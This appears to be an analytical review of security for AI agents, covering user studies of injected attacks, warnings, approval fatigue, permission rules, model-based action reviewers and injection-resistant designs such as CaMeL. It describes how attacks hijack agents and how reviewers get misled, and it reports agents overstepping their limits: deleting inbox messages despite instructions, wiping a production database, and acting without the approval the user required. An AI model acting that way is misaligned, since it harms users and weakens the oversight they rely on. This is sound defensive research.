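| Write cover letters | Perception | Write "Universität" for "University" | Read the letter |
| Choose a job candidate | Perception | Inflate one candidate's qualifications | Compare the résumés |
| Write a medical report | Perception | Overstate a patient's depression score | Add up the questionnaire |
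| Assess a candidate's code | Perception | Misjudge its quality | Read the code and its comments |
| Research a question | Perception | Turn off its search tool and invent citations | Open the citations |
| Find a software package | Memory | Recommend a malicious look-alike | Look up the package's publisher |
| Book an appointment and a flight | Memory | Mention heart surgery in the flight booking | Read the special requests |
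| Answer email | Memory | Send out personal details and delete the evidence | Perhaps nothing left in the mailbox |
| Compare rides | Action | Add $10 to a competitor's fare | Look up the competitor's fare |

After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. The researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the attack. Those participants then described what seemed wrong, and the researchers counted an attack as identified only if the description captured how it worked.

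The study's best-known results, 8.6% perceiving an attack and 2.7% identifying it, come from the group with the weakest warning. The paper's other figures show that the 8.6% is a share of tasks, not of participants as the abstract states. The 183 people in that group did 549 tasks. They reported something odd after 47 and correctly explained the attack after 15. In the other 32 cases, they had only a vague suspicion or suspected the wrong thing. Across all groups, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at least once.

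Neither percentage measures how many people would have avoided harm. A traveler who looked up the competitor's fare would have been safe without knowing how the attack worked, while one who answered "unsure" might have booked the attacker's ride anyway. Every task in the study also included an attack, so we can't tell how often people would find something odd in the work of an agent that hadn't been manipulated.

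Participants' confidence poorly predicted their performance. About three quarters felt able to spot problems in an AI system's output, and about as many said they often or always double-checked it. Yet those who reported frequent checking noticed 8.26% of attacks, against 8.22% for the rest. People who trusted the agent's answer least during a task noticed 23.2%, against 7.0%. The researchers take this as evidence that skepticism protects people, but participants rated their trust after finishing the task, so noticing the attack may have caused the low trust.

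The paper's conclusion that people recognize risky tasks but don't act more safely has a similar problem. Participants rated the medical attack the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, and noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But in the sample questionnaire, participants read an explanation of the attack before rating its severity. If the medical questionnaire used the same order, the ratings reflect what participants thought in hindsight.

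Those explanations may also have pushed the main result, 8.6%, above the rate for people who suspect nothing, because participants who had just learned that the first agent was compromised had reason to suspect the next one. The laboratory setting could have lowered the figure, because participants had none of their own money or patients at stake and may have assumed that the researchers' agent was safe. The study is good evidence that people often miss this kind of deception, but 8.6% does not predict how often the baker would notice a wrong payment.

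### Technical experts as monitors

The researchers compared three warnings. One group saw a notice once, at the start. Another saw an icon and a short reminder beside every response. For the last group, a dialog stopped the task when the agent's output looked suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing. The table gives the share of tasks after which participants reported something unusual, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages and group sizes.

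| Warning | Everyone | IT specialists | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% (47 of 549) | 6.8% (14 of 207) | 9.6% (33 of 342) |
| Reminder beside each response | 20.0% (36 of 180) | 18.4% (16 of 87) | 21.5% (20 of 93) |
| Alert that interrupts | 25.0% (45 of 180) | 22.2% (14 of 63) | 26.5% (31 of 117) |

IT specialists did slightly worse under every warning. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that specialists judge the quality of an agent's work but assume the process behind it is sound.

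The evidence for a paradox is weak, though that explanation is plausible. Across all three groups, specialists noticed something after 12.3% of tasks and other participants after 15.2%. Even if every task were independent, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five. The most striking result came from the task with the malicious software package, where specialists noticed none of the attacks and the others noticed 8.1%. The percentages fit groups of about 22 specialists and 37 others, so three people may account for the difference. A safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no large advantage.

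Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analyzed more than 25 million security warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome during normal browsing. Linux users, who tend to be technically skilled, ignored 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. But Linux users were less likely than Windows users to ignore Chrome's malware warnings, and an operating system is only a rough sign of skill.

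A company shouldn't assume that an agent is safe just because an engineer reads its output. An engineer trying to finish a task has the same distractions as anyone else. A human monitor also adds less protection if the same tricks fool both the person and the agent. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) planted deceptive designs on 55 real shopping and service websites and tested 29 people and five agents. Both groups avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time. Suppose a design fools the agent and its user 60% of the time each. It would fool both 36% of the time if their errors were independent, but 60% of the time if they failed on the same pages.

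These findings don't establish how useful experts are as designers. The specialists in Li and colleagues' study knew about computing, and the researchers leave open whether the result holds in medicine, hiring or finance. More importantly, the participants were trying to complete a task, and nobody had asked them to look for an attack. Experts who help design a system are asked to find threats in advance, and they have more time to do it. A fraud investigator might miss a changed account number on a busy afternoon but still know, when helping to design a payment agent, that every changed number needs a check.

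### Warnings that arrive at the right moment

Only 24% of participants who got the opening notice said they had noticed it. It appeared before they had anything to decide and was gone by the time the agent gave them a corrupted answer. Li and colleagues attribute this to "task-focused tunneling", in which people focus so much on a task that they have little attention left for security. One participant, an IT professional, said they missed the risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems".

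The researchers therefore favor warnings that interrupt. With the interrupting alert, participants correctly explained the attack after 17.2% of tasks, up from 2.7% with the opening notice, though the alert may have helped them explain it. The case for interrupting people instead of reminding them is weaker. The alert raised the share of tasks in which people noticed something from 20% to 25%, a difference that could easily be chance. The groups may also have differed in more than their warnings, because the paper describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people but reports results from groups of 183, 60 and 60.

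Li and colleagues also want checking to be easy. The interrupting alert raised the share of users who noticed something from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web research, but only from 7.9% to 15% for ride comparisons and from 9.3% to 15% for email. These numbers are rough, because the alert group had about 20 people per task, so 15% is three people and 40% is eight. The difficulty of checking is still a plausible explanation for the difference between tasks. A strange spelling is easy to see once an alert prompts the user to look, but confirming a competitor's fare means leaving the agent and searching elsewhere.

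Some of the effort of checking comes from the system's design. A log of sent messages that the agent couldn't edit would have made the email attack much easier to find. A warning that "this payment may be risky" leaves the baker to work out what is wrong, whereas if the screen showed the plumber's old and new account numbers, she could see that the account had changed.

Warnings can also reassure people who should be worried. Participants who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack often trusted AI systems more afterwards. One said that the alerts "improved my overall sense of safety". In the alert group, people who missed the attack also rated the experience as more pleasant than those who noticed it, with averages of 4.59 and 3.96 out of 5. The researchers cite the high ratings to argue that people value being interrupted, but the ratings seem to be better evidence of false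 reassurance.

Every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure how people respond after many false alarms. Browsers have shown warnings, including many false ones, to very large numbers of people for years.

| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Site may contain malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection may not be secure (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

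These rates, from Akhawe and Felt, contradict the old belief that people ignore every warning. Earlier laboratory studies had found that most participants clicked through SSL warnings. In one, more than 40% said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The same bias could have made participants in Li and colleagues' study look more careless than they would be at work.

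SSL warnings appear when a browser can't confirm that its connection to a website is private. They are often false alarms caused by a badly configured site, whereas malware and phishing warnings are almost always right, and people may have learned the difference. Chrome users also dismissed the most common kind of SSL error fastest and most often, as we would expect if frequent warnings wear out attention. Requiring more clicks had little effect. People opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of SSL warnings, so the warning itself has to include anything they need to make the decision.

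Google has since tried to keep new browser warnings rare. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would, by default, warn people before they first opened a public site without a secure connection, but would not keep repeating the warning for sites they visited regularly. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. An agent that handles fifty emails a day would need a very accurate detector to warn its user that rarely.

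### Understanding a warning and obeying it

A warning can fail at several points. For example, a person may know that chatbots make mistakes and still not check an answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews studies of how people respond when chatbots that speak for organizations such as banks and hospitals give wrong answers. According to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say*, the review treats doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and acting differently as separate steps. Most of the studies measured only whether people relied on the answer.

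People can also obey a warning without understanding it. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) rewrote Chrome's SSL warning in short, plain sentences. They asked people whether ignoring it while checking email might lead to malware or let a hacker read the email. The new text raised the share who correctly chose the second answer from 37.7% to 49.2%, which is no better than guessing between two answers. When the warning was for a bank's website, only 18% correctly said that bank statements were the information at risk, and most people thought everything listed as a possible answer was.

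Obedience was a different matter. The team tested the new text and the new design separately on people using early versions of Chrome.

| Version | Share of warnings obeyed |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design | 58.3% |

Changing the warning's text alone made almost no difference. The new design gave the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". After Google released it to everyone, the share of people who obeyed the warning rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later, so the effect didn't depend on novelty. Felt and colleagues had wanted people to understand the warning and regarded obedience as second best.

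This approach suits a warning about an agent only if one option is obviously safe. When a payment looks wrong, the safe button can hold the money until the baker has phoned the plumber. But a recruiter who learns that a ranking may be corrupt still has to choose a candidate, and none of the options is obviously safe. The recruiter has to understand which part of the answer is unreliable, and may have to reread the original résumés.

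The warning should also come from software that the agent can't control. Otherwise, an attacker who can influence the agent's answers could have it explain the warning away, or write a false one that pushes the user toward a harmful choice.

People might need fewer warnings if they could recognize bad answers. Staddon and Oprea, in *Better LLM Alignment by Empowering Humans to Safely Interact with LLMs* (2025), call for research on signs of a bad answer that ordinary users could learn to spot. One candidate comes from an earlier study of security questions, in which GPT-4's answers were more likely to have flaws when they did not begin by addressing the question. This sign might help users catch unintentional errors, but an attacker who knew about it could make the agent answer directly.

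### Training by simulated attack

Li and colleagues propose using their platform as a "security flight simulator", where people learn from experiencing a harmless attack. Their evidence comes mainly from an end-of-study question about whether participants would be more cautious with agents in future.

The paper's abstract says that more than 90% of users who perceived risks reported increased caution, but its introduction attributes this to "deceived users", which suggests the people who missed the attack. The detailed results support the abstract, but give the figure only for the groups with the reminder or the alert. People who noticed an attack were much more likely to promise caution than people who didn't, so the training seems to have had less effect on those who needed it most.

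Even for the people who noticed, the study measured stated intentions, not later behavior. Those who noticed also started with less trust in AI than the others, averaging 3.68 on a five-point scale against 3.96, so some of their caution may have predated the study. Because the researchers explained the attacks to participants, the results can't separate the effect of experiencing an attack from the effect of hearing about one.

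Field tests give reason to doubt that phishing training works. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Daniele Lain and colleagues followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Employees who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw a training page, but the page did not make them more resistant to phishing and may have made them more susceptible. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues ran ten simulated campaigns over eight months with more than 19,500 hospital employees. Training lowered the failure rate by less than two percentage points.

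Training people who use agents might work better, since many have never heard of this kind of attack and have more to learn. A convincing test would expose trained and untrained people to a new attack weeks after the training, in an agent they use for their own work, and count how many stopped it. It would also need to count the legitimate results they rejected.

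## Asking the user for permission

A permission system makes an agent wait until a person, a rule or another program allows an action, whereas warnings and training leave the agent free to act while its user looks for signs of trouble. When asked for permission, a user could stop a payment to a fraudster if she checks the account number before pressing "Allow".

### The precedent on Android phones

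Early versions of Android, Google's phone operating system, showed users a list of permissions when they installed an app. Version 2.2 had 134 possible permissions, and the user had to either accept everything on an app's list or cancel the installation.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what randomly chosen permissions allowed an app to do. The questions were hard even for the researchers. After writing them, they found out that any app could view and edit the photo library without permission, which changed the correct answer to the question about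 the camera.

About a fifth of the laboratory participants noticed permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues hoped that this minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews of suspicious apps. That could work for an app that thousands of people install in the same form. But only the baker sees an agent's request to pay her plumber's invoice, so no other user can have checked it for her.

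In 2015 Google changed Android so that apps asked for sensitive permissions when they first needed them. This gave people some context for the decision, but only for the first use. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Primal Wijesekera and colleagues recorded what apps accessed on 36 people's phones and then asked the owners about it. The owners would have liked to block more than a third of the requests. Someone who lets a map app use their location while they are using the map may not want it to check their location at night.

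### Four ways to control an agent

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026, many of them tools for programmers. Sixteen let people limit what the agent could reach, 15 used approval prompts, and 14 accepted written policies, such as standing rules. Most of the mature products combined several of these. Since then, the use of a second model to review each action has spread quickly.

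| Form | What the user sees | What the software enforces | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | A request to allow or refuse one action | The action waits for an answer | The user approves out of habit |
| Standing rule | A choice of allow, ask or never for a kind of action | The same treatment for everything the rule covers | The rule covers too much, or puts the decision off |
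| Limit on folders or accounts | A list of what the agent may open | Everything else stays out of reach | Users widen the limit and rarely narrow it |
| Review by a second model | Usually nothing, unless the model blocks an action | The action waits for the model's decision | The model takes a vague request as consent, or an attacker misleads it |

### Approval prompts and fatigue

An approval prompt gives strong protection to people who read it. But according to Wang and colleagues, a programmer who asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to reorganize a login system may face dozens of prompts, one for each changed file or command. This can lead to approval fatigue, the reflexive approval that Meta's executives described.

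Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company later gave a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the actions were probably safe, so these rates do not prove that users were careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they can be critical. However, people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and a single command gives them less to disagree with.

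In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This pattern fits fatigue, although testers who approve prompts carelessly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so programmers might be more careful at work.

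The content of an approval prompt also matters. Wang and colleagues found that some products ask users to approve an action but give almost no detail about it. Many coding agents show the raw command, which is little help to someone who can't read it. Attackers can also use the prompt to deceive people by making a harmful action look harmless.

### Standing rules

With a standing rule, the user decides in advance how the system will treat a whole kind of action. The user sets the rule on a settings screen or by pressing "always allow" in a prompt, and ordinary software can then apply it without involving the model. A standing rule works badly when it covers more than the user intended, as Matt Robb's "Allow Always" did.

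Programmers make similar mistakes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, examined how OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent. A sizable minority had allowed every command that begins with "python". Such a command can do almost anything on the computer that the user can, because Python is a general programming language. One person had allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its safety checks off, without asking. At Anthropic, June 2026 data showed that about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules to allow shell commands, and many of these rules were about as broad as the Python one. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. Frequent prompts can therefore weaken security by pushing people to turn them off, even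 people who would have read them.

Some products accept policies in ordinary sentences. These are easy to write, but in several products only the model enforces them, and it receives them as part of its input. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A rule in the harness would have held each deletion until she answered.

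A rule about consequences, such as "never spend money", is harder to enforce because the software has to recognize which tools spend money. Yan built a program that uses a model to sort tools into categories by their names and descriptions. In simulations, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The tools in this test had ordinary descriptions, but an attacker could write a misleading one to get a malicious tool past the rule.

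### Limits on folders and accounts

The user can limit an agent to a chosen folder or a connected account, and the operating system or another layer of ordinary software blocks access to everything else. The agent can then work inside the limit without interrupting anyone. However, the limit won't stop a bad action inside it. An agent with access to the baker's payment account can still pay the wrong person.

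The permissions a user can grant are often too broad. In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) explain that to have an agent add one event to a calendar, a user must typically let it read or change every other event too. Their system divides an account into smaller parts, and each permission combines a part with an action, such as reading the last five transactions on one card. Before a call goes through, the system checks what access it needs and refuses it if the user hasn't granted all of that access. This could prevent an agent from reading a card's entire history when its task concerns one recent purchase. It works only if each app's developers map its data correctly and users choose suitable limits, and choosing may be hard when there are so many small parts.

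Limits also tend to widen. Each "always allow" adds a permission, and Wang and colleagues found few products that helped people reverse these additions or see how much they had accumulated. They attribute one serious accident to overly broad limits. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database, the live data behind a working service. The agent's settings had let it write to live systems during development work.

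### Review by a second model

A second model can decide in the user's place whether to allow an action. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules first allow actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A classifier reviews the rest. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking, and reasons longer only about actions that fail this check. If it blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

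The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent nor a planted instruction could persuade the reviewer to approve something. As a result, the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. A reviewer of this kind for the baker's agent would receive her request to pay the plumber's latest invoice, followed by a payment call with an account number. It would receive neither the fraudulent newsletter nor the invoice, so it couldn't tell that the account number was wrong.

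In Anthropic's tests, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but mistook something in the session for permission. For example, the model could treat a user's request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as consent to overwrite their history, which the request does not mention.

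OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, called Auto-review, examines only actions that would cross the agent's limits. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the limits. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the 7 rejections, so it stopped to ask the user 3 times instead of 720. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overreached, but testers also misled it into approving commands. According to OpenAI, users must still approve each app that Codex operates through the screen.

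Both companies describe these systems as imperfect, but asking the user may be worse. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that it had allowed. The test favored the model somewhat because the commands were clearly dangerous, and the result does not include how many safe commands it would have blocked. Neither limitation seems large enough to explain the gap. An attentive expert might still do better than the model, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

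The results against prompt injection are harder to interpret. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to make 720 attempts to hijack each of several agents. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no reviewer, so the test could hardly show what the reviewer added. The test is more informative about OpenAI's product, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review.

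### The case for keeping people involved

Wang and colleagues argue that models cannot fully take over these decisions. A reviewing model has to compare an action with what the user wants, but a request such as "fix this bug" does not specify which files the agent may change. Sometimes the answer depends on facts only the user knows, so even a perfect model could not work it out. They cite research in which coding agents that could ask for clarification did up to 74% better than agents that could not. They also warn that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate a model guarding it. By contrast, a rule such as "read only files in this folder" expresses the user's wishes directly, and software can check it without interpreting anything. Finally, they cite the products as evidence, because 21 development teams had all kept people involved.

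The argument about missing information is the most convincing. It fits Anthropic's finding that its reviewer's mistakes were mostly about consent. But it supports asking people what they want, which is different from asking them to approve every step. The point about direct statements also applies much better to a well-chosen rule than to one of many clicks on "Allow". The behavior of companies is weaker evidence, since a company may use prompts because they are easy to build or shift responsibility to the user.

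One objection is that models are improving quickly. Wang and colleagues reply that better models will make fewer errors but will still lack information the user never gave, and that a guard with the same weakness as the agent does not become safe when both improve. The first point is sound, but the second overlooks designs like Anthropic's, in which the guard never reads the content where an attacker would hide instructions. Such a guard doesn't share all of the agent's weaknesses, though it can still make mistakes.

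Another objection is that people can't keep up with everything agents do. Wang and colleagues agree that current products ask too much of people, but they want to involve people in better ways rather than involve fewer people. They also think this work isn't only for interface designers, because designing a good permission prompt requires understanding attacks as well as human attention.

To illustrate fatigue, the paper says that people click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them. It appears to cite the wrong source for this, which, judging by its title, is a study of how analysts in security operations centers, who monitor organizations' networks for attacks, regard their alarms. Akhawe and Felt measured two click-through rates for SSL warnings, and the higher, about 70% in Chrome, was well below 90%. The case for approval fatigue doesn't depend on the 90% figure, because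 the data from Claude Code are more direct evidence.

### What commercial agents did with their users' choices

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals, nearly all from research papers, for letting individual users set an agent's permissions. Twelve aim to require little work from the user, eleven to define rules precisely, and twelve to enforce rules with the same result every time, but none achieves all three. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

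The researchers then tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They created new accounts, granted a few permissions, gave each agent some tasks and tried to revoke the permissions. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking. A browser log showed that the system had marked the action as not requiring approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft does little harm, and the user had asked for one. But users who chose "Needs approval" had reason to expect Claude to ask first, and they could not turn off the automatic review without blocking the tool.

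In Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, users could not revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but the old session kept it and could still be opened from the app's history. The researchers found no remedy except uninstalling the app or using the operating system's own controls. A user who later regretted granting access would probably assume that closing the task was enough to revoke it.

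OpenAI's products handled permission in sharply different ways. ChatGPT's chat mode asked the user to approve every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and used Gmail freely. Codex was more open about automatic review, which stayed off until the user turned it on but then applied to every tool in the session. These products change quickly, so some details may be out of date.

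The findings are difficult to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' statement that no deployed system relies on a model alone to decide whether an action is safe. Part of the difference is timing, since Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026 and announced the same change for most Claude apps in October. But Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) had introduced the feature as a preview in March, before Wang and colleagues' survey closed. Their statement holds if it means that products also have fixed rules and some way to involve a person, but it no longer holds for many individual actions, which run on a model's approval without a person reviewing them.

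Michael and Roesner agree that users need control and transparency, but they put more weight on enforcement that does not depend on constant user interaction. They add that some agents must not take their permissions from the user. A customer service agent, for example, may have users who are trying to misuse it, as the Instagram hijackers did with Meta's assistant.

### Three designs compared

Yan tested how people without a software background would use such controls. In August 2026, 113 adults in the United States supervised a simulated agent through one day of email, travel and errands. One group approved or refused each action individually. For a second group, a model handled some actions and passed the rest to the participants. The third group first set a rule of allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and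 opening private information.

Eleven of the day's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass nobody had requested. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions.

| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
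| Review by a model | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Users' own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, with setup |

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead under all three designs.

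Yan had a model judge the 18 actions once, before the study. The model allowed eight and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The participants then approved 46% of that overreach, so the figure for model review doesn't measure how well a model blocks overreach on its own.

Participants used the rules to decide very little in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for every rule. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions triggered permission prompts, and participants approved 133 of those.

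This explains why the rules did not help much, but not why people who set rules did worse than people who had none. If everyone had chosen "ask" throughout, each case of overreach would have produced a prompt, just as it did for people who were asked about every action. When the rules settled a case without a prompt, they worked fairly well, blocking 31 cases of overreach and letting 15 through. People who had set rules did worse because they approved more often when prompted.

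| Overreach action | Approved: every action | Approved: model review | Approved: own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
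| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All prompts about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Yan's data can't show why. Perhaps people who had just set rules felt they had already dealt with the dangerous cases, so a prompt looked like a formality. Participants reported a similar sense of control under all three designs, so those with the weakest protection did not feel that anything was missing.

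Choosing "ask" was reasonable given what participants knew. Three of the categories mixed necessary actions with overreach, so "never" could have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. But the tasks never required private information, and 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask" for it, then approved 32 of the 46 requests. If everyone had chosen "never" for this one category, the group would have blocked about 54% of overreach, roughly as much as the group with model review.

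The experiment has several weaknesses. Yan at first assigned people to the three designs at random, but later added 19 participants only to the group with rules, bringing it to 35. Without them, the gap between setting rules and approving every action was still 25.0 points, but only 16 of the randomly assigned people had set rules. The day was also a simulation, with no real money or messages and no attacker. Overreach was not always harmful either, as many people would be glad of a call to confirm their flight.

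The 59.6% figure for approving every action probably makes approval prompts look better than they are. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants often had reason to refuse, and the day ended before they had time to tire. By contrast, Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and seven in eight approved it.

Yan proposes that interfaces show people which decisions an "ask" rule will leave for later. A system could also detect repeated approvals and suggest a narrower rule. For the baker, that rule might allow payments to the account her flour supplier has always used but require approval for any new account. For actions that people can undo, a short countdown could replace the prompt and give the user time to cancel.

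### Predicting the user's answer

A system that finds patterns in people's approvals could also answer for them. Wijesekera and colleagues tried this on Android in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), a field study with 131 people. Their program learned from each person's earlier decisions and behavior, and asked only when its prediction was uncertain. It predicted people's privacy decisions correctly 96.8% of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as a system that asks once and remembers the answer. Predictions for AI agents are less accurate so far. Wang and colleagues cite a model called AutoPermissions that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. They suggest that such a model could draft rules for people to edit.

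Accuracy in predicting users' approvals is a poor measure of safety when people approve almost everything. Claude Code's users accept 97% of permission prompts, so a program that always predicted approval would be right 97% of the time and block nothing. A program trained on tired users' clicks would also learn to approve requests they had accepted without reading.

People's answers also depend on when they are asked. Before Yan's simulated day, participants said what the agent should do in a series of similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later received a prompt about the same kind of overreach, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it. A program that learned from the earlier answers would have refused all 24, while one that learned from the clicks might have allowed them.

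## Designs that ask less of the user

Developers can also cut the number of permission prompts, without predicting anyone's answers, by building the agent so that a hijacked model can do little harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this rule with current language models, so they describe six designs for agents that do less.

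In the strictest design, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot built this way could send a customer a link to her last order or to the password settings. Text planted in a product review can't influence the chatbot because it never reads reviews. But a model built this way also can't summarize emails, so the baker's agent needs a design that lets it read them.

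### Access for one task

An agent's task changes with every request, so under least privilege its access should change too. When the baker asks for a summary of her mail, the harness could give the model a tool for reading email and withhold the tools for sending email and making payments. An instruction planted in an email to pay a fraudster would then fail.

In one simple design, the model picks the tools for a task before it reads anything untrusted, and ordinary software disables the rest. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. They used AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 20 times against one with preselected tools.

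This defense brings a large gain for little effort, but it can't help when the task and the attack need the same tool. An agent that answers email has to be able to send it, so an attacker can get private data out in a plausible message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

Finer permissions, like those in the system that Sharma and Grossman built, narrow this gap. For example, an agent that may create calendar events but not change them can't delete an appointment to make room for a meeting. Even fine permissions leak some information. An agent that can read only this week's calendar can learn about next week from an event marked "weekly".

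### Fixing the plan before reading

An attacker can also try to reorder an agent's actions or add new ones. A plan-first agent prevents this by listing its actions before it reads anything except the user's request. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read today's calendar and then email the boss. Ordinary software carries out the plan, so hidden instructions in a calendar invitation can't add a step or change the recipient, although they can still alter the text of the email. Security engineers call this protection control-flow integrity.

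Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness this way, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. They didn't measure the loss, and their reasoning doesn't hold for a request such as "deal with the landlord's email".

A fixed plan would not have saved the baker's money, either. Her agent would plan to find the plumber's invoice, extract the account number and pay. The fraudulent newsletter could redirect the payment without adding a step to that plan, by changing the account number used in the last step.

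### One model plans and another reads

Simon Willison proposed a stronger separation in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Its answers are stored in variables, which the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing their contents. The privileged model might write "pay the amount in variable 1", and ordinary software fills in the figure when it makes the payment.

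The quarantined model can still give a false answer, so it helps to limit its possible answers. For example, an agent collecting a month's invoices can have a separate copy of the model read each file and answer only yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can then still be misclassified, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea in a system called CaMeL. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, the software around it records where each value came from and who may read it. The software checks these records against security policies before every tool call. A policy could forbid payments to any account number taken from an email, which would stop the newsletter fraud. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's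 tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

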